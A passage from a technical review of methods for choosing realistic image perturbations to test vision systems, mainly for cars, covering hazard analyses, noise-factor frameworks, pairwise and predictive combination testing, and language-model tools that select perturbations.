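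For each group, every frame has a severity of "none", "low" or "high". The severity is "high" if the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes how people or vehicles look. An impact score compares an algorithm's performance across these severities. A score of 0 means the hazard has no effect, and 0.5 means it halves performance.

The groups include several conditions missing from ImageNet-C, such as rain, glare and a dirty windscreen. But the impact score compares frames of different streets, so it can't isolate the effect of a hazard as well as a perturbation can. Each score also requires splitting 141 frames three ways, so some of the groups are probably small. A tester using coded perturbations could also separate motion blur from poor focus, because she would know which one she had applied. Real frames are still useful for checking whether her version of a hazard resembles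 the real one.

WildDash also contains 15 negative tests, where the system should recognise that it can't do its job. They include an upside-down road scene, an aquarium and a close-up of a white wall. An upside-down image works as a negative test, even though it isn't a relevant perturbation for a car, because the correct answer is "this input is invalid".

The team extended this work in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022), which presented WildDash 2, with more than 5,000 driving scenes, and experimental classifiers that detect visual hazards to help pick out challenging frames. The checklist had grown to over 1,000 entries by the time of *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023), a dissertation that brought the work together. Other researchers have used CV-HAZOP to choose image transformations for experiments with human viewers.

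### Starting from the vehicle's actions

CV-HAZOP starts with light and works towards the algorithm's output. Analysts using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead treat the whole machine as a control loop, identify which of its actions would be unsafe, and work backwards to possible causes.

For the car at the crossing, one unsafe action is braking too late for a pedestrian. This might happen because the network detected her late, perhaps because a wiper had just smeared dirt across the windscreen. Another is braking hard on an empty road, possibly because the network mistakes a raindrop on the glass for a person.

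An analyst who works this way knows why each perturbation is on the list. She has less reason to include a blur that only affects buildings, and the words "too late" give her a reason to test sequences of frames as well as single images. But the control loop doesn't show how a smeared windscreen affects light, so she still needs someone who knows optics, or a checklist such as CV-HAZOP, to supply the physical causes. It seems sensible to use STPA to decide which errors matter and HAZOP to find conditions that could produce them.

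Celik and others used STPA to derive safety requirements for machine-learning perception components, according to Patel and colleagues' review of work related to ISO 21448. Another study used it to find hazardous control actions in a lane-keeping system. These analyses produce requirements and causes, which a tester would still have to turn into perturbations.

Qi and colleagues instead extend HAZOP to systems that contain machine learning. Their method, HILLS, applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the model's development, and the model's internal structure. They tried it on an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock.

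At the system level, the analysis combined the guide word "no" with "action" for the flow of data from the camera to the classifier. If the camera briefly sends nothing, the robot may take no action and the current may push it off course, so the analysis suggests acoustic guidance as a backup. At the development level, combining "wrong" with "label" identified the risk that people mislabel the training data, which lowers the model's accuracy. Inside the model, the analysis covered problems such as unsuitable layer settings. It also added guide words, including "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which it reserves for data that an attacker has altered.

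This covers causes of failure that CV-HAZOP's model of light and cameras wasn't meant to cover in detail, but it helps less with choosing perturbations. A tester can imitate a missing or corrupted frame. She can't apply mislabelled training data or a badly chosen setting to a test image, because those are faults in how the developers built the model, though they might explain why the model fails on an image.

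Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and communicate than STPA, although they planned to explore STPA in later work. They illustrate HILLS with one example and don't measure whether it finds more hazards than other methods.

### What the checklist leaves open

A test set with an example of each of the 289 stereo-vision hazards would have 100% coverage, even if its only example of fog were a single hazy frame. It might contain no thick fog, and no fog at night. The coverage figure ignores all 41,616 possible pairs of hazards. It also gives a rare hazard, such as an object that visibly shrinks during the exposure, as much weight as fog. A manufacturer that reported 100% coverage would be describing only the listed hazards, and its cars could still encounter others on the road. Zendel and colleagues don't consider the list final, and intended to update it with lessons from testing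 and from systems in use.

The entries are also descriptions in words, and some are much easier to code than others. Overexposure takes a few lines of code. Another entry describes a reflecting object so close to the camera that the algorithm mistakes the mirrored scene for a real one. To add the pedestrian's reflection to a shop window, a tester would need a 3D model of the street to work out what the glass reflects. Hazards such as an object without texture may be easier to photograph than to simulate. Zendel and colleagues treat each entry that a dataset lacks as an informal specification for a new test case. The tester can choose either approach, so two teams could cover the same entry with very different tests.

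The list also depends on which experts take part. Some decide what each combination of words means, and others decide which entries apply to a task. If nobody on the team has dealt with road salt on a camera, the team may never think of it, whichever guide words it uses. In the stereo trial, Zendel and colleagues reported the six experts' combined verdict but not how often they agreed. Qi and colleagues concede that selecting guide words is "arguably a quite subjective activity", since two experts may use different words to arrive at the same cause. Patel and colleagues list reliance on expert knowledge as a limitation of several methods in their review, because it makes the results vary.

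### Do guide words help?

The usual reply is that experts would miss even more without guide words. People who brainstorm freely tend to name what they have seen recently or what their field discusses, which for vision researchers may well mean the perturbations in ImageNet-C. Guide words make them consider combinations they would otherwise skip. Zendel and colleagues report that even combinations where the guide word fitted the location badly inspired interpretations that they think would have been hard to find otherwise.

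That is the judgement of the people who ran the analysis. None of the perception work described here compares a group that used guide words with a group that didn't. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers ran two such experiments, one with students and one with professionals. Participants read step-by-step descriptions of how people would use a program and listed events that could interrupt each step, such as a user leaving out required data. Those who used HAZOP guide words found more events than those who worked without a method, but were slower.

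Even so, *Automated events identification in use cases* (Jurkiewicz and Nawrocki, 2015) summarises earlier research as showing that people find less than a third of events by hand. The experimenters had no complete list to compare against, so they pooled the valid events found by around 100 participants. An event that nobody thought of didn't count as missed, so the true share could be lower.

Listing what can interrupt a program is a different task from listing what can spoil an image, and experts in optics might do better or worse. But the result gives some support to using guide words, and more to having several people work separately and then merge their lists, as the CV-HAZOP team did.

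## Which perturbations follow from the sensor and its surroundings, and in what combinations?

A HAZOP team has to find a meaning for each combination of guide word and parameter. Engineers can also follow the camera from the factory through years on the road, noting what could make its images worse. Reliability engineers have a standard chart for this, the parameter diagram or P-diagram, which separates what a device should do from the sources of variation that make it deviate. They call these sources noise factors, a term that covers much more than grain in a dark image.

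### Five groups of noise factors

*A Framework to Analyze Noise Factors of Automotive Perception Sensors* (Chan, Dhadyalla and Donzella, 2020) used the diagram to list 16 noise factors for LiDAR. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2022) then applied the approach to car cameras and classified 30 noise factors. The diagram has five standard groups of noise factors. The last column of this table suggests how a tester might imitate an example from each group.

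| Group | Examples for a camera | Possible perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing variation | Lens out of line with the sensor; impure lens material | Blur that worsens towards one side |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics; a mount loosened by vibration | Extra noise; a slight tilt |
| Usage | Scratches, dirt, a knock that moves the camera | Patches and streaks; a shifted frame |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | A darker, noisier image |
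| Interaction with other systems | Windscreen distortion, unstable power, electromagnetic interference | Uneven blur across the frame |

If a team records all its test images with one new car, its data will cover only one lens, one windscreen and almost no wear, however far the car drives. It will miss most of the first three groups, and the diagram makes this gap easy to notice.

The windscreen is one noise factor outside the camera. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) explains that manufacturers can't control a windscreen's curvature and thickness well enough over small areas. This matters if a network is trained on images from a roof camera and then used behind the glass. The researchers simulated different windscreens by drawing random values for Zernike coefficients, numbers that describe how an optical surface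 distorts the light passing through it. They used second-order coefficients, which describe defocus and astigmatism (where lines in different directions come into focus at different distances). They drew the values uniformly, so a badly distorted windscreen was as likely as a typical one. This is a reasonable way to measure a network's sensitivity, but the average result wouldn't describe a real fleet of cars.

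*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) examines camera failures by component: the lens, camera body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor. Simulated condensation and ice severely affected every object detector in the study. Some detectors used two cameras, and the failure of one severely reduced their performance. A component list is easier to check against a parts catalogue than a P-diagram, but it can more easily omit the windscreen, which isn't part of the camera.

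### Two noise factors at once

Li and colleagues chose two noise factors, obstruction and windscreen distortion, which they describe as omnipresent and independent of each other. They applied these factors to camera images, separately and then together, and measured how well deep neural networks performed on the altered images. The performance loss from both factors together was not the sum of the two separate losses, so they recommend analysing several noise factors at the same time.

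The loss from two factors together can differ from the sum of their separate losses even when the factors act independently. Suppose that, of the pedestrians a detector finds in clean frames, it still finds 90% through an obstruction and 80% through a distorted windscreen. If the factors act independently, it will find 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% with both, a loss of 28%, whereas the separate losses sum to 30%. The case for testing combinations is much stronger if the loss is far above 28%. This could happen if detections depended on pedestrians' legs whenever distortion blurred their outlines, and the obstruction then covered their legs.

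In a more dramatic example, Chan and colleagues took one scan from a LiDAR with 32 vertically stacked lasers on a car that had just passed a crossroads. They deleted the points from five of the lasers, to imitate a partly blocked lens, and simulated heavy rain of 7 mm an hour. An algorithm then grouped neighbouring points into objects. With either problem alone, the nearby vehicles still appeared as groups of points, although some had lost their shape. With both, most were missing or unrecognisable, even 5 to 10 metres away. Chan and colleagues chose the settings to have the largest effect on this particular scan, and they used a simple grouping algorithm, not a trained detector. The result is good evidence that two problems that are tolerable alone can together make a sensor useless, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

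Both studies simulated their noise factors. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) analyses data that cameras, LiDAR and radar collected in winter test campaigns, and describes new laboratory methods for testing noise factors. Measurements like these should help testers check whether their simulations are realistic.

### The York framework

A list of 30 noise factors doesn't tell a manufacturer which combinations its detector has to handle. Shahbeigi and colleagues, most of them at the University of York, build on Li and colleagues' list in three stages:

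1. Experts select the noise factors that matter for the task. They rate each one by whether it changes the intensity of pixels, their position or both, and give it two or three discrete states. A lens scratch, for instance, can be normal, low or high. The experts also note which factors tend to occur together.
2. Within each of the five groups, every combination of states becomes a cell in a grid, unless the experts consider it impossible.
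3. Each combination becomes the condition in a safety requirement. For example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position, under the conditions in row 1 of the grid. Row 1 of the usage grid describes a camera with no damage, and later rows extend the same requirement to a scratched or dirty one.

The first stage leaves out any factor that only changes the frame rate or causes dropped frames, because the remaining images look normal. This is risky for a moving car, which at 50 km/h travels 7 metres without new images if its camera freezes for half a second.

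The resulting table contains 22 factors. It doesn't include rain or fog in the air, so a tester would have to add them from the ODD. The states multiply as follows:

| Group | Factors | States multiplied | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing variation | 5 | 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 | 72 |
| Change over time | 4 | 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144, minus 36 | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
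| Interaction with other systems | 4 | 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 | 24 |

Only the Usage grid has cells removed. It is missing 36, which matches the number of cells in which something hits the vehicle but the camera stays in place. Removing those cells would be sensible, since an impact that doesn't move the camera probably leaves the image unchanged.

The five grids have 252 cells between them. A computer that takes 40 seconds per cell (2,000 frames at 50 a second) would finish them in under three hours. But separate grids never combine factors from different groups. Low light belongs to the environment, dirt to usage and windscreen distortion to interaction with other systems, so no cell describes a dirty windscreen at dusk. Even the pair of factors that Li and colleagues tested would never meet. Covering every combination across groups means multiplying the grids:

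$$72 \times 36 \times 108 \times 12 \times 24 = 80{,}621{,}568$$

This total follows arithmetically from the paper's figures, but Shahbeigi and colleagues don't state it. Testing that many situations would take the same computer about 102 years. They acknowledge that the framework has a problem of scale and leave methods for finding the most critical situations to future work.

In their position paper, they assume, for illustration, that sensor engineers and safety assessors have approved the factors, and they don't run an experiment. So there is no evidence yet that a team using the grids would find failures that a team without them would miss.

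The definitions of the states also need work. A scratch counts as "low" if the perception system can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs object detection. A requirement to detect pedestrians reliably through a "high" scratch would therefore be impossible to meet, and testers wouldn't know which state they were testing until they had run the test. Defining the states by physical measures, such as the scratch's width and the share of the lens it covers, would avoid both problems.

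### Sorting by cause as well as appearance

Lists such as ImageNet-C's mostly group perturbations by what they look like. Becker and colleagues, whose example of three kinds of blur came up earlier, label each perturbation twice. One label gives its main cause: the environment, the sensor and its optics, image processing and compression, or a fault in transferring the data. The other gives its main visible effect, such as noise, blur, a colour change or an obstruction. They use the labels to form twelve groups. (By "causal" they only mean where in the imaging process a problem arises. They don't claim to have measured cause and effect statistically.)

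They sorted 59 existing perturbations this way: 19 from ImageNet-C and its extensions, 24 from research on how people perceive image quality, and 16 that simulate real camera and system failures. This makes gaps in a list easy to see. By their mapping, ImageNet-C's fifteen standard perturbations fall into eight of the twelve groups. The other four groups are colour and white balance, obstruction, faults in the data path, and problems that develop over time, such as flicker or dropped frames. All four could affect the camera at the crossing.

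Becker and colleagues then ran object detectors on 5,000 everyday photographs, applying one perturbation at a time. The simulated camera and system failures included abrupt breakdowns that the usual benchmark perturbations don't represent well. This supports adding such failures to a test list, although the photographs weren't taken from cars and the tests used single images.

Knowing the cause of each perturbation also helps a tester combine perturbations in the order they physically occur. For example, dirt on the windscreen comes after fog and before lens blur, and compression comes last. Chan and colleagues did the same for LiDAR, removing the blocked lasers before simulating rain, since rain can't affect a beam that never leaves the sensor. Becker and colleagues recommend that testers always report the order they used.

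The twelve groups are more helpful for checking a finished list than for choosing individual perturbations. Lens blur and motion blur share a group and a cause, "sensor and optics", although Becker and colleagues argue that they need separate tests. A tester who took one perturbation from each group would leave out at least one of them.

### From sensor parameters to images

Testers can use Kitware's NRTK to simulate perturbations, such as lens blur, based on the parameters of the sensor and the conditions around it. NRTK uses pyBSM, an open-source library that models how light travels to a sensor and how the sensor records it. The tester changes a physical quantity, such as the focal length, the aperture or the distance between pixels, and the software calculates the effect on the image. NRTK can also simulate changes to the scene before capture and compression afterwards.

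The focal length shows why this is useful. Suppose the windscreen camera has a focal length of 5 mm and its pixels are 0.003 mm apart. An adult 1.75 metres tall and 50 metres away has a height in the image of

$$\frac{5\ \text{mm} \times 1.75\ \text{m}}{0.003\ \text{mm} \times 50\ \text{m}} \approx 58\ \text{pixels}$$

If the manufacturer switches from a 5 mm lens to a 4 mm lens, the person in the image shrinks to about 47 pixels. A tester can simulate the new lens before anyone fits it to a car. The tester can also use manufacturing tolerances to choose perturbations. If the supplier only guarantees the 5 mm focal length to within 2%, the tester can try 4.9 mm and 5.1 mm.

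One physical change often affects several properties of an image. Halving the area of the aperture halves the light, so a pixel that received 400 photons, with random variation of about √400 = 20 (5%), now receives 200, with variation of about 14 (7%). This makes the image noisier, but the smaller aperture also brings more of the scene into focus. A tester who sets noise and blur separately could easily produce a combination that this camera never would.

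NRTK's documentation recommends parameter ranges that match real operation, and warns that the effect of changing several parameters together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. It also describes the perturbations as approximations and says testers should present the results as "indicative of potential sensitivity", not as proof that a system will fail. It advises using them to decide which real conditions are worth recording. That seems right, but testers still have to choose which combinations to test.

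### Covering every pair

Software testers often deal with large numbers of combinations by making sure that every pair of settings occurs in at least one test. This is pairwise testing. Take three factors from the York usage grid: obstruction (none, light or heavy), lens scratch (none, light or heavy) and misplacement (the camera is straight or shifted). Together they have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, but nine tests are enough to cover every pair. Each entry in this table is one test and gives the position of the camera:

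| | No scratch | Light scratch | Heavy scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No obstruction** | Straight | Shifted | Straight |
| **Light obstruction** | Shifted | Straight | Shifted |
| **Heavy obstruction** | Straight | Shifted | Straight |

To build the set of tests, the tester writes the nine pairs of obstruction and scratch in a three-by-three grid. She then alternates the camera's position like the colours on a chessboard, so that every row and column contains both positions. The nine tests cover all 21 pairs: nine of obstruction and scratch, six of obstruction and position, and six of scratch and position. Fewer than nine tests can't cover them all, because each test covers only one pair of obstruction and scratch.

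The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Taguchi's L36 array, a standard 36-row table from industrial quality control, is large enough to cover every pair of states among all 22 factors in the York table, although a tester would have to adjust it to avoid impossible combinations. The 36 tests would take 24 minutes at 40 seconds each.

Pairwise tests can miss failures that need three or more conditions. Suppose the detector copes with a heavy scratch and a heavy obstruction together, and with either of them when the camera has shifted, but fails when all three occur. The table combines a heavy scratch with a heavy obstruction only when the camera is straight, so the detector could pass all nine tests. It could also pass them all and fail on any of the eight other combinations that the table leaves out. Pairwise tests also can't reveal problems with factors or severities that aren't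 on the list. When a test fails, the tester has to reset one factor at a time to find out which ones caused the failure.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of testing assumes most failures involve only a few interacting conditions. The assumption makes sense for ordinary software, where a bug may appear only when two particular settings conflict. It is less obvious for neural networks, which can also fail when several small effects add up. Fog, dusk and a dirty windscreen might each remove some of a pedestrian's contrast and together leave too little. Arif and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this, since accuracy tended to fall and vary more as they applied more perturbations at once.

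### Predicting the untested combinations

The tool TestifAI tests single perturbations and pairs, then estimates the results for larger combinations. In the main experiments, Arif and colleagues used three perturbations with six severity levels each, including zero. That gives 6³ = 216 combinations: one with unaltered images, 15 with a single perturbation, 75 with two and 125 with three. TestifAI tests the 91 combinations with at most two perturbations and predicts the results for the other 125.

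If perturbations acted independently, a model's accuracy under a combination of them could be predicted by multiplying its accuracies under each one. Arif and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate perturbations, which predicts 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. They suggest a statistical test that compares such products with the measured results for pairs. The rule only works well for models that are almost perfect on unaltered images, because it counts the errors a model makes on those images once for each perturbation. The driving-scene detector in the experiments had an accuracy of 82.2% on unaltered images. For two perturbations with no effect, the rule would predict 0.822 × 0.822 = 68%, although the accuracy would still be 82.2%. Dividing each result by the accuracy on unaltered images first would fix this.

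TestifAI trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees (here 100), on the record of which altered inputs the network got right. The forest doesn't rely on independence, so it can learn, for instance, that blur causes more errors in dark images. TestifAI saves more time by processing the inputs in batches and stopping a test once the accuracy estimate has settled.

Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, detecting objects in driving scenes, recognising German traffic signs, and judging whether two written questions mean the same thing. They also ran every combination, which took about 47 hours for one of the tasks, to compare each prediction with the true result. They report an overall error in estimated robustness of less than 7%, with 60 to 80% fewer runs of the network. Skipping the triples removes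 125 of the 216 combinations, or 58%. Early stopping accounts for the rest of the reduction, though it made no further difference on the language task.

The savings should grow with the number of perturbations. With four, only 171 of the 1,296 combinations involve two perturbations or fewer. Even a forest trained only on singles and pairs had average errors comparable with those for three perturbations. Arif and colleagues also found that starting with singles and pairs consistently gave better predictions than training on the same number of tests chosen at random from all the combinations.

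The predictions were less accurate for severe conditions. When all three perturbations were at severity 3 or higher, where TestifAI had run no tests, the error in average accuracy reached 10.9 percentage points. With an error that size, a detector predicted to find 95% of pedestrians could fall short of a manufacturer's 90% requirement. Arif and colleagues recommend running a modest number of triples when testers suspect complicated interactions, because doing so improved the predictions in their experiments. For a safety case, it would be sensible to use TestifAI to find the combinations that look worst and then test those directly.

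TestifAI also cannot discover a relevant perturbation that its user left out. The driving-scene experiments included enlarging images by up to six times, which has no obvious counterpart for a fixed camera behind a windscreen. An accurate prediction for a combination that includes such enlargement is weak evidence about safety on the road.

### Combinations that can't occur or that destroy the image

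A tester can remove impossible combinations, such as snow during a desert heatwave, but should be careful with ones that only sound contradictory. The York environment grid allows low light with a saturated sensor, which can happen at night when oncoming headlights overexpose one part of a frame while the rest is almost black. Factors that usually occur together deserve more tests in combination, but they should still be tested separately. Shahbeigi and colleagues note that scratches and obstructions often occur together, and their usage grid rightly keeps cells for a lens that is scratched but clean.

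Other combinations can occur but leave nothing to recognise. TestifAI's developers flag them with a measure called Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the altered images as a group with the originals. A higher score means that the altered images look less like normal ones. Adding up the severities is simpler but unreliable. In one example, four perturbations at severities 1, 1, 3 and 5 gave a score of 0.043 and an image the developers considered probably valid. Three perturbations with the same total severity of 10 gave a score of 0.088 and an image they considered probably invalid. KID isn't fully reliable either, because they also found pairs of images with equal scores where the object was identifiable in only one. Someone still has to inspect a sample of the images and set a threshold for the task.

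Deleting a bad combination from a set of pairwise tests can leave a pair of conditions untested. Suppose a heavy obstruction, a light scratch and a shifted camera together hide the whole crossing, and that test is the only one of the nine that combines a heavy obstruction with a shifted camera. If the tester deletes it, she loses that pair, so she should add a test with the same obstruction and camera position but no scratch. If the crossing is still hidden, the obstruction and the camera shift are enough to hide it, and she has found a condition in which the car should detect that its view is blocked and slow down.

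## Can experts and language models name the relevant perturbations?

A tester can ask people who know the system or its surroundings what to add to the list that these combinations are built from. More recently, researchers have asked language models the same question, since they are quicker and cheaper to consult.

### Interviews, workshops and failure reports

In an interview, a tester asks one person at a time what makes the images worse. For the camera at the crossing, she might talk to a test driver, a windscreen fitter and someone who draws the boxes around pedestrians. The fitter may know that the camera sometimes sits at a slightly different angle after a repair, which the others would have no reason to know. But people tend to leave out what they have stopped noticing. A driver might never mention a smear on the glass because he is used to leaning to see around it, which the camera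 can't do.

In a workshop, people can build on each other's answers. The fitter's remark about repairs might prompt an optics engineer to ask whether the new glass has a different coating. But groups tend to follow the first or most senior speaker, which is another reason to collect everyone's list before the discussion. A workshop will also miss perturbations outside the participants' experience.

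Failure reports have the advantage of describing conditions that really occurred. Their main weakness is that they leave out failures nobody noticed. If the network misses a pedestrian but the driver brakes anyway, there may be no report. A new product has no reports. A report such as "braked late, wet evening" also doesn't show whether the cause was water on the glass, darkness or reflections from the road. The tester would have to reproduce each of these separately to find out.

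### Lists that researchers write themselves

In published work, the researchers often supply the domain knowledge themselves. *Robustness analysis of machine learning models using domain-specific test data perturbation* (Lambert, Schuster and colleagues, 2023) tests models by altering data in ways specific to the domain. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger example from medicine, compiles 40 perturbations for eight kinds of imaging. Twelve of them, such as Gaussian noise and rotation, suit any image. The other 28 imitate problems of particular equipment or procedures, such as the streaks that metal causes in CT scans, ghosting in MRI, and bubbles in front of an endoscope. Cui and colleagues don't describe asking clinicians to choose or check the list.

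They report that nine of the 15 perturbations that most harmed segmentation were specific to medicine, and suggest that standard benchmarks may therefore underestimate the risks of deployment. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the segmentation tests used only 19 perturbations, so the top 15 includes all but four of them. Between nine and 13 of the 19 (47 to 68%) must have been medical, so a 60% share of the top 15 is about what one would expect if medical perturbations were no more harmful than the others.

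The average losses are more informative. Cui and colleagues measured how far the model's outline overlapped with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, with all its weights retrained, medical perturbations reduced overlap more than generic ones on photographs of skin (0.034 against 0.020) and on both eye datasets. They reduced it less on brain scans (0.011 against 0.022) and endoscopy images (0.031 against 0.046). When the task was to draw a box around something named in a question, compression and Gaussian noise, which are not specific to medicine, harmed performance most. So a hospital would want to test both specialised and generic perturbations.

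*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that divides an image into square patches and rotates, hides, blurs or shuffles them. Before running a test, the user fills in a template that states a hypothesis, for example that rotating 50% of the patches leaves the correct label unchanged in 90% of the images. The template is useful because it makes the user decide in advance whether the label should stay the same, but it doesn't make her consider whether the change can happen. Du and colleagues say their perturbations reflect potential changes in operating environments, yet it is hard to think of a camera fault that would rotate small squares of a picture in place.

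### Watching a network respond

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web application that lets experts experiment with perturbations, whereas interviews rely on what people remember. Perturber displays a 3D scene next to a network's predictions and internal activity. Users can move the camera, change the lighting or background, or morph the object into a different shape, and the predictions update immediately. They can also launch an adversarial attack or compare two versions of a network side by side.

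Five machine-learning researchers tried Perturber in case studies. Sietzen and colleagues report that it helped these users quickly generate hypotheses about where models were vulnerable. The team then tested some of the hypotheses quantitatively and replicated the users' insights with other networks and images. These checks matter because a striking effect in one scene could easily be specific to that scene or network.

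The participants were experts on neural networks, and they found out which changes affect a network. Someone with other expertise would have to determine whether those changes occur on a road or in a hospital. A tester who watches predictions flip may also favour whichever changes produce the most dramatic results. She can avoid this by writing down each idea from such a session and applying the four tests of relevance before adding it to the list.

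### Writing the priorities down

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that choosing tests should start with a written list of priorities for each task. They examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many medical uses. About 31% came with no robustness assessment. For another third, the developers pointed to consistent performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence because nobody generally knows how the datasets differ. Only about 6% had results on deliberately shifted data, and about 10% had results on data from external sites.

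Xian and colleagues start from the premise that a robustness test has to connect a mechanism that degrades the input to a measure of performance that somebody wants to protect. Doing this for every mechanism and every kind of user would take too much work. Researchers often simplify the problem by testing all changes within some mathematical distance of the original input, but this includes many changes that would never occur and may miss realistic ones. Xian and colleagues therefore propose focusing on the kinds of degradation that people commonly anticipate in use, an idea they took from software engineering, where teams with limited time run the most important tests first.

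They call the resulting list a robustness specification, and wrote one for an imaginary assistant that drafts radiology reports from MRI scans. The specification covers scans from the four leading scanner vendors, variations in contrast, cropping and resolution, common imaging artefacts, and images that aren't MRI scans. It also allows the assistant to refuse to write a report if the image quality is too low. A specification for the windscreen camera could likewise list conditions and acceptable responses, with entries such as "glass from every approved supplier" and "windscreen too dirty to see through (the car may slow down and alert the driver)".

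This format is sensible, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved. "Common imaging artefacts" is a single line, and a tester would still have to find out which artefacts are common. Xian and colleagues want the research community to endorse specifications and stakeholders to take part in testing, but they don't give a procedure for choosing the priorities. They also haven't tested whether teams with a specification find more failures than teams without one.

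Focusing on commonly anticipated problems could also exclude rare ones, which may be the most dangerous. Their suggestion to link specifications to incident reporting may partly address this. The specification would serve as a template for reports, and users' reports would help identify weaknesses. A template for the car might include fields for the state of the windscreen and the position of the sun, so that a tester could reproduce an incident that would otherwise be reported only as "braked late, wet evening".

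### How DeepBench asks a language model

Koddenbrock and colleagues, whose flip rate measures consistency without labels, also automated the choice of perturbations. Their tool, DeepBench, works as follows:

1. The user writes a short description of the domain. It can cover the source of the images, how they are likely to vary and what the model will be used for.
2. DeepBench inserts this description into a prompt, together with a fixed menu of 16 perturbations and a one-line explanation of each.
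3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replies with a selection from the menu and a reason for each choice.
4. DeepBench converts the reply into a configuration file that lists the perturbations and their parameters. It then applies them to the user's images and measures how the vision model performs.

The perturbations to choose from are horizontal and vertical flips, rotation, a change of perspective, brightness, contrast, colour shift, shadow, rain, clouds, and two kinds each of warping, noise and blur.

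To check the selections, Koddenbrock and colleagues ran the prompt ten times for each of six domains: medical images, driving, manufacturing, faces, satellite images and handheld photographs of food. They chose each domain's final list by majority vote. They also specified which perturbations GPT-4o should always or never select for particular domains. For example, GPT-4o had to select clouds for satellite images and could not select them for medical images, manufacturing or faces. GPT-4o's selections satisfied every rule.

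### What the DeepBench test measures

The ten runs provide very little evidence about which perturbations are relevant. Koddenbrock and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its replies, to zero. At that setting, a model picks the most likely next word each time, so ten replies to the same prompt should be almost identical. If GPT-4o wrongly left out motion blur in the first run, it would probably do so in the other nine, and the majority vote would not correct the mistake.

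The rules do address relevance, but they are easy to satisfy. With 16 perturbations and six domains, there are 96 decisions to make. The rules cover 38 of them:

| | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Must select: brightness, contrast and Gaussian noise in every domain | 18 |
| Must select: other combinations | 12 |
| Must not select | 8 |
| No rule | 58 |

A program that selected everything except the eight forbidden combinations would also pass, though its lists would hardly be tailored to anything. For driving, the rules determine seven of the 16 decisions and leave the others open, such as whether to include elastic warping.

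The people who built the tool also wrote the rules, and they don't say whether they did so before seeing GPT-4o's choices. They describe the exercise as a sanity check, which is fair because it would have caught obvious mistakes, such as suggesting clouds in an X-ray.

The rule requiring horizontal flips for faces is doubtful. A mirrored face keeps its expression, so its label stays correct, but most cameras don't record people in mirror image. GPT-4o justified the rule by calling flipping "a simple yet effective way to increase dataset diversity", which is a reason to train on flipped faces but has little to do with what a camera will record.

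This may be because the prompt is worded as a request for recommendations on data augmentation (altering training images to add variety), addressed to GPT-4o as an expert in the subject. A tester who wanted relevant perturbations would do better to describe where the camera is and ask what could happen to its images there.

The menu has no option for fog, snow, glare or a dirty lens, and better wording wouldn't fix that. GPT-4o couldn't select fog even if it had extensive information about driving in it. Whoever wrote the menu had already made the most important decisions by choosing its options. Koddenbrock and colleagues acknowledge the fixed set as a limitation.

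Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues have since repeated their check with more models. *Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, a paper under review in 2026, compares eleven language models, using a different random seed for each of the ten runs. Three models broke no rules: GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout-17B. Size was a poor guide, since some large models broke more rules than mid-sized ones. The paper describes the rules as encoding "expert prior knowledge" but doesn't identify the experts.

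Agreement between models from different developers is better evidence than agreement between ten runs of the same model. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well share blind spots. Newer models might choose more carefully than these eleven, but they couldn't select fog either, because it isn't on this menu.

### Proposals without a menu

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) gave language models more freedom. They wanted difficult test scenarios for a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The robot senses its surroundings with a simple LiDAR.

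The method runs on a laptop and uses two language models. The first reads descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, then proposes layouts of tiles and obstacles, four at a time. The second criticises each layout, and the first revises it. (When Hodge and colleagues had a single model review its own work, they noticed a bias towards confirming it.) The simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot does badly enough, for example succeeding in 45 runs or fewer, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise it has to propose something different from its recent attempts.

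Hodge and colleagues compared 512 layouts from this process with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the language model's layouts. However, the language model generally used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes used more obstacles than allowed, while the random generators varied both numbers. A crowded room is harder to cross however the obstacles are arranged. A fairer comparison would have used a random generator that always placed ten obstacles and 20 tiles, to show how much the arrangement itself contributed.

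The layouts also came with written descriptions, which were an unreliable guide to difficulty. In one layout, the obstacles were described as blocking the most direct routes, yet the robot had no collisions and never ran out of time in 50 runs. According to the model's description, the revised version of another layout cleared a corridor near the start to improve reliability. Collisions fell from 144 to 89, but the number of runs that timed out rose from two to 15. The reasons GPT-4o gave in DeepBench deserve the same caution, because even a convincing explanation of why a perturbation matters is a hypothesis that still has to be tested.

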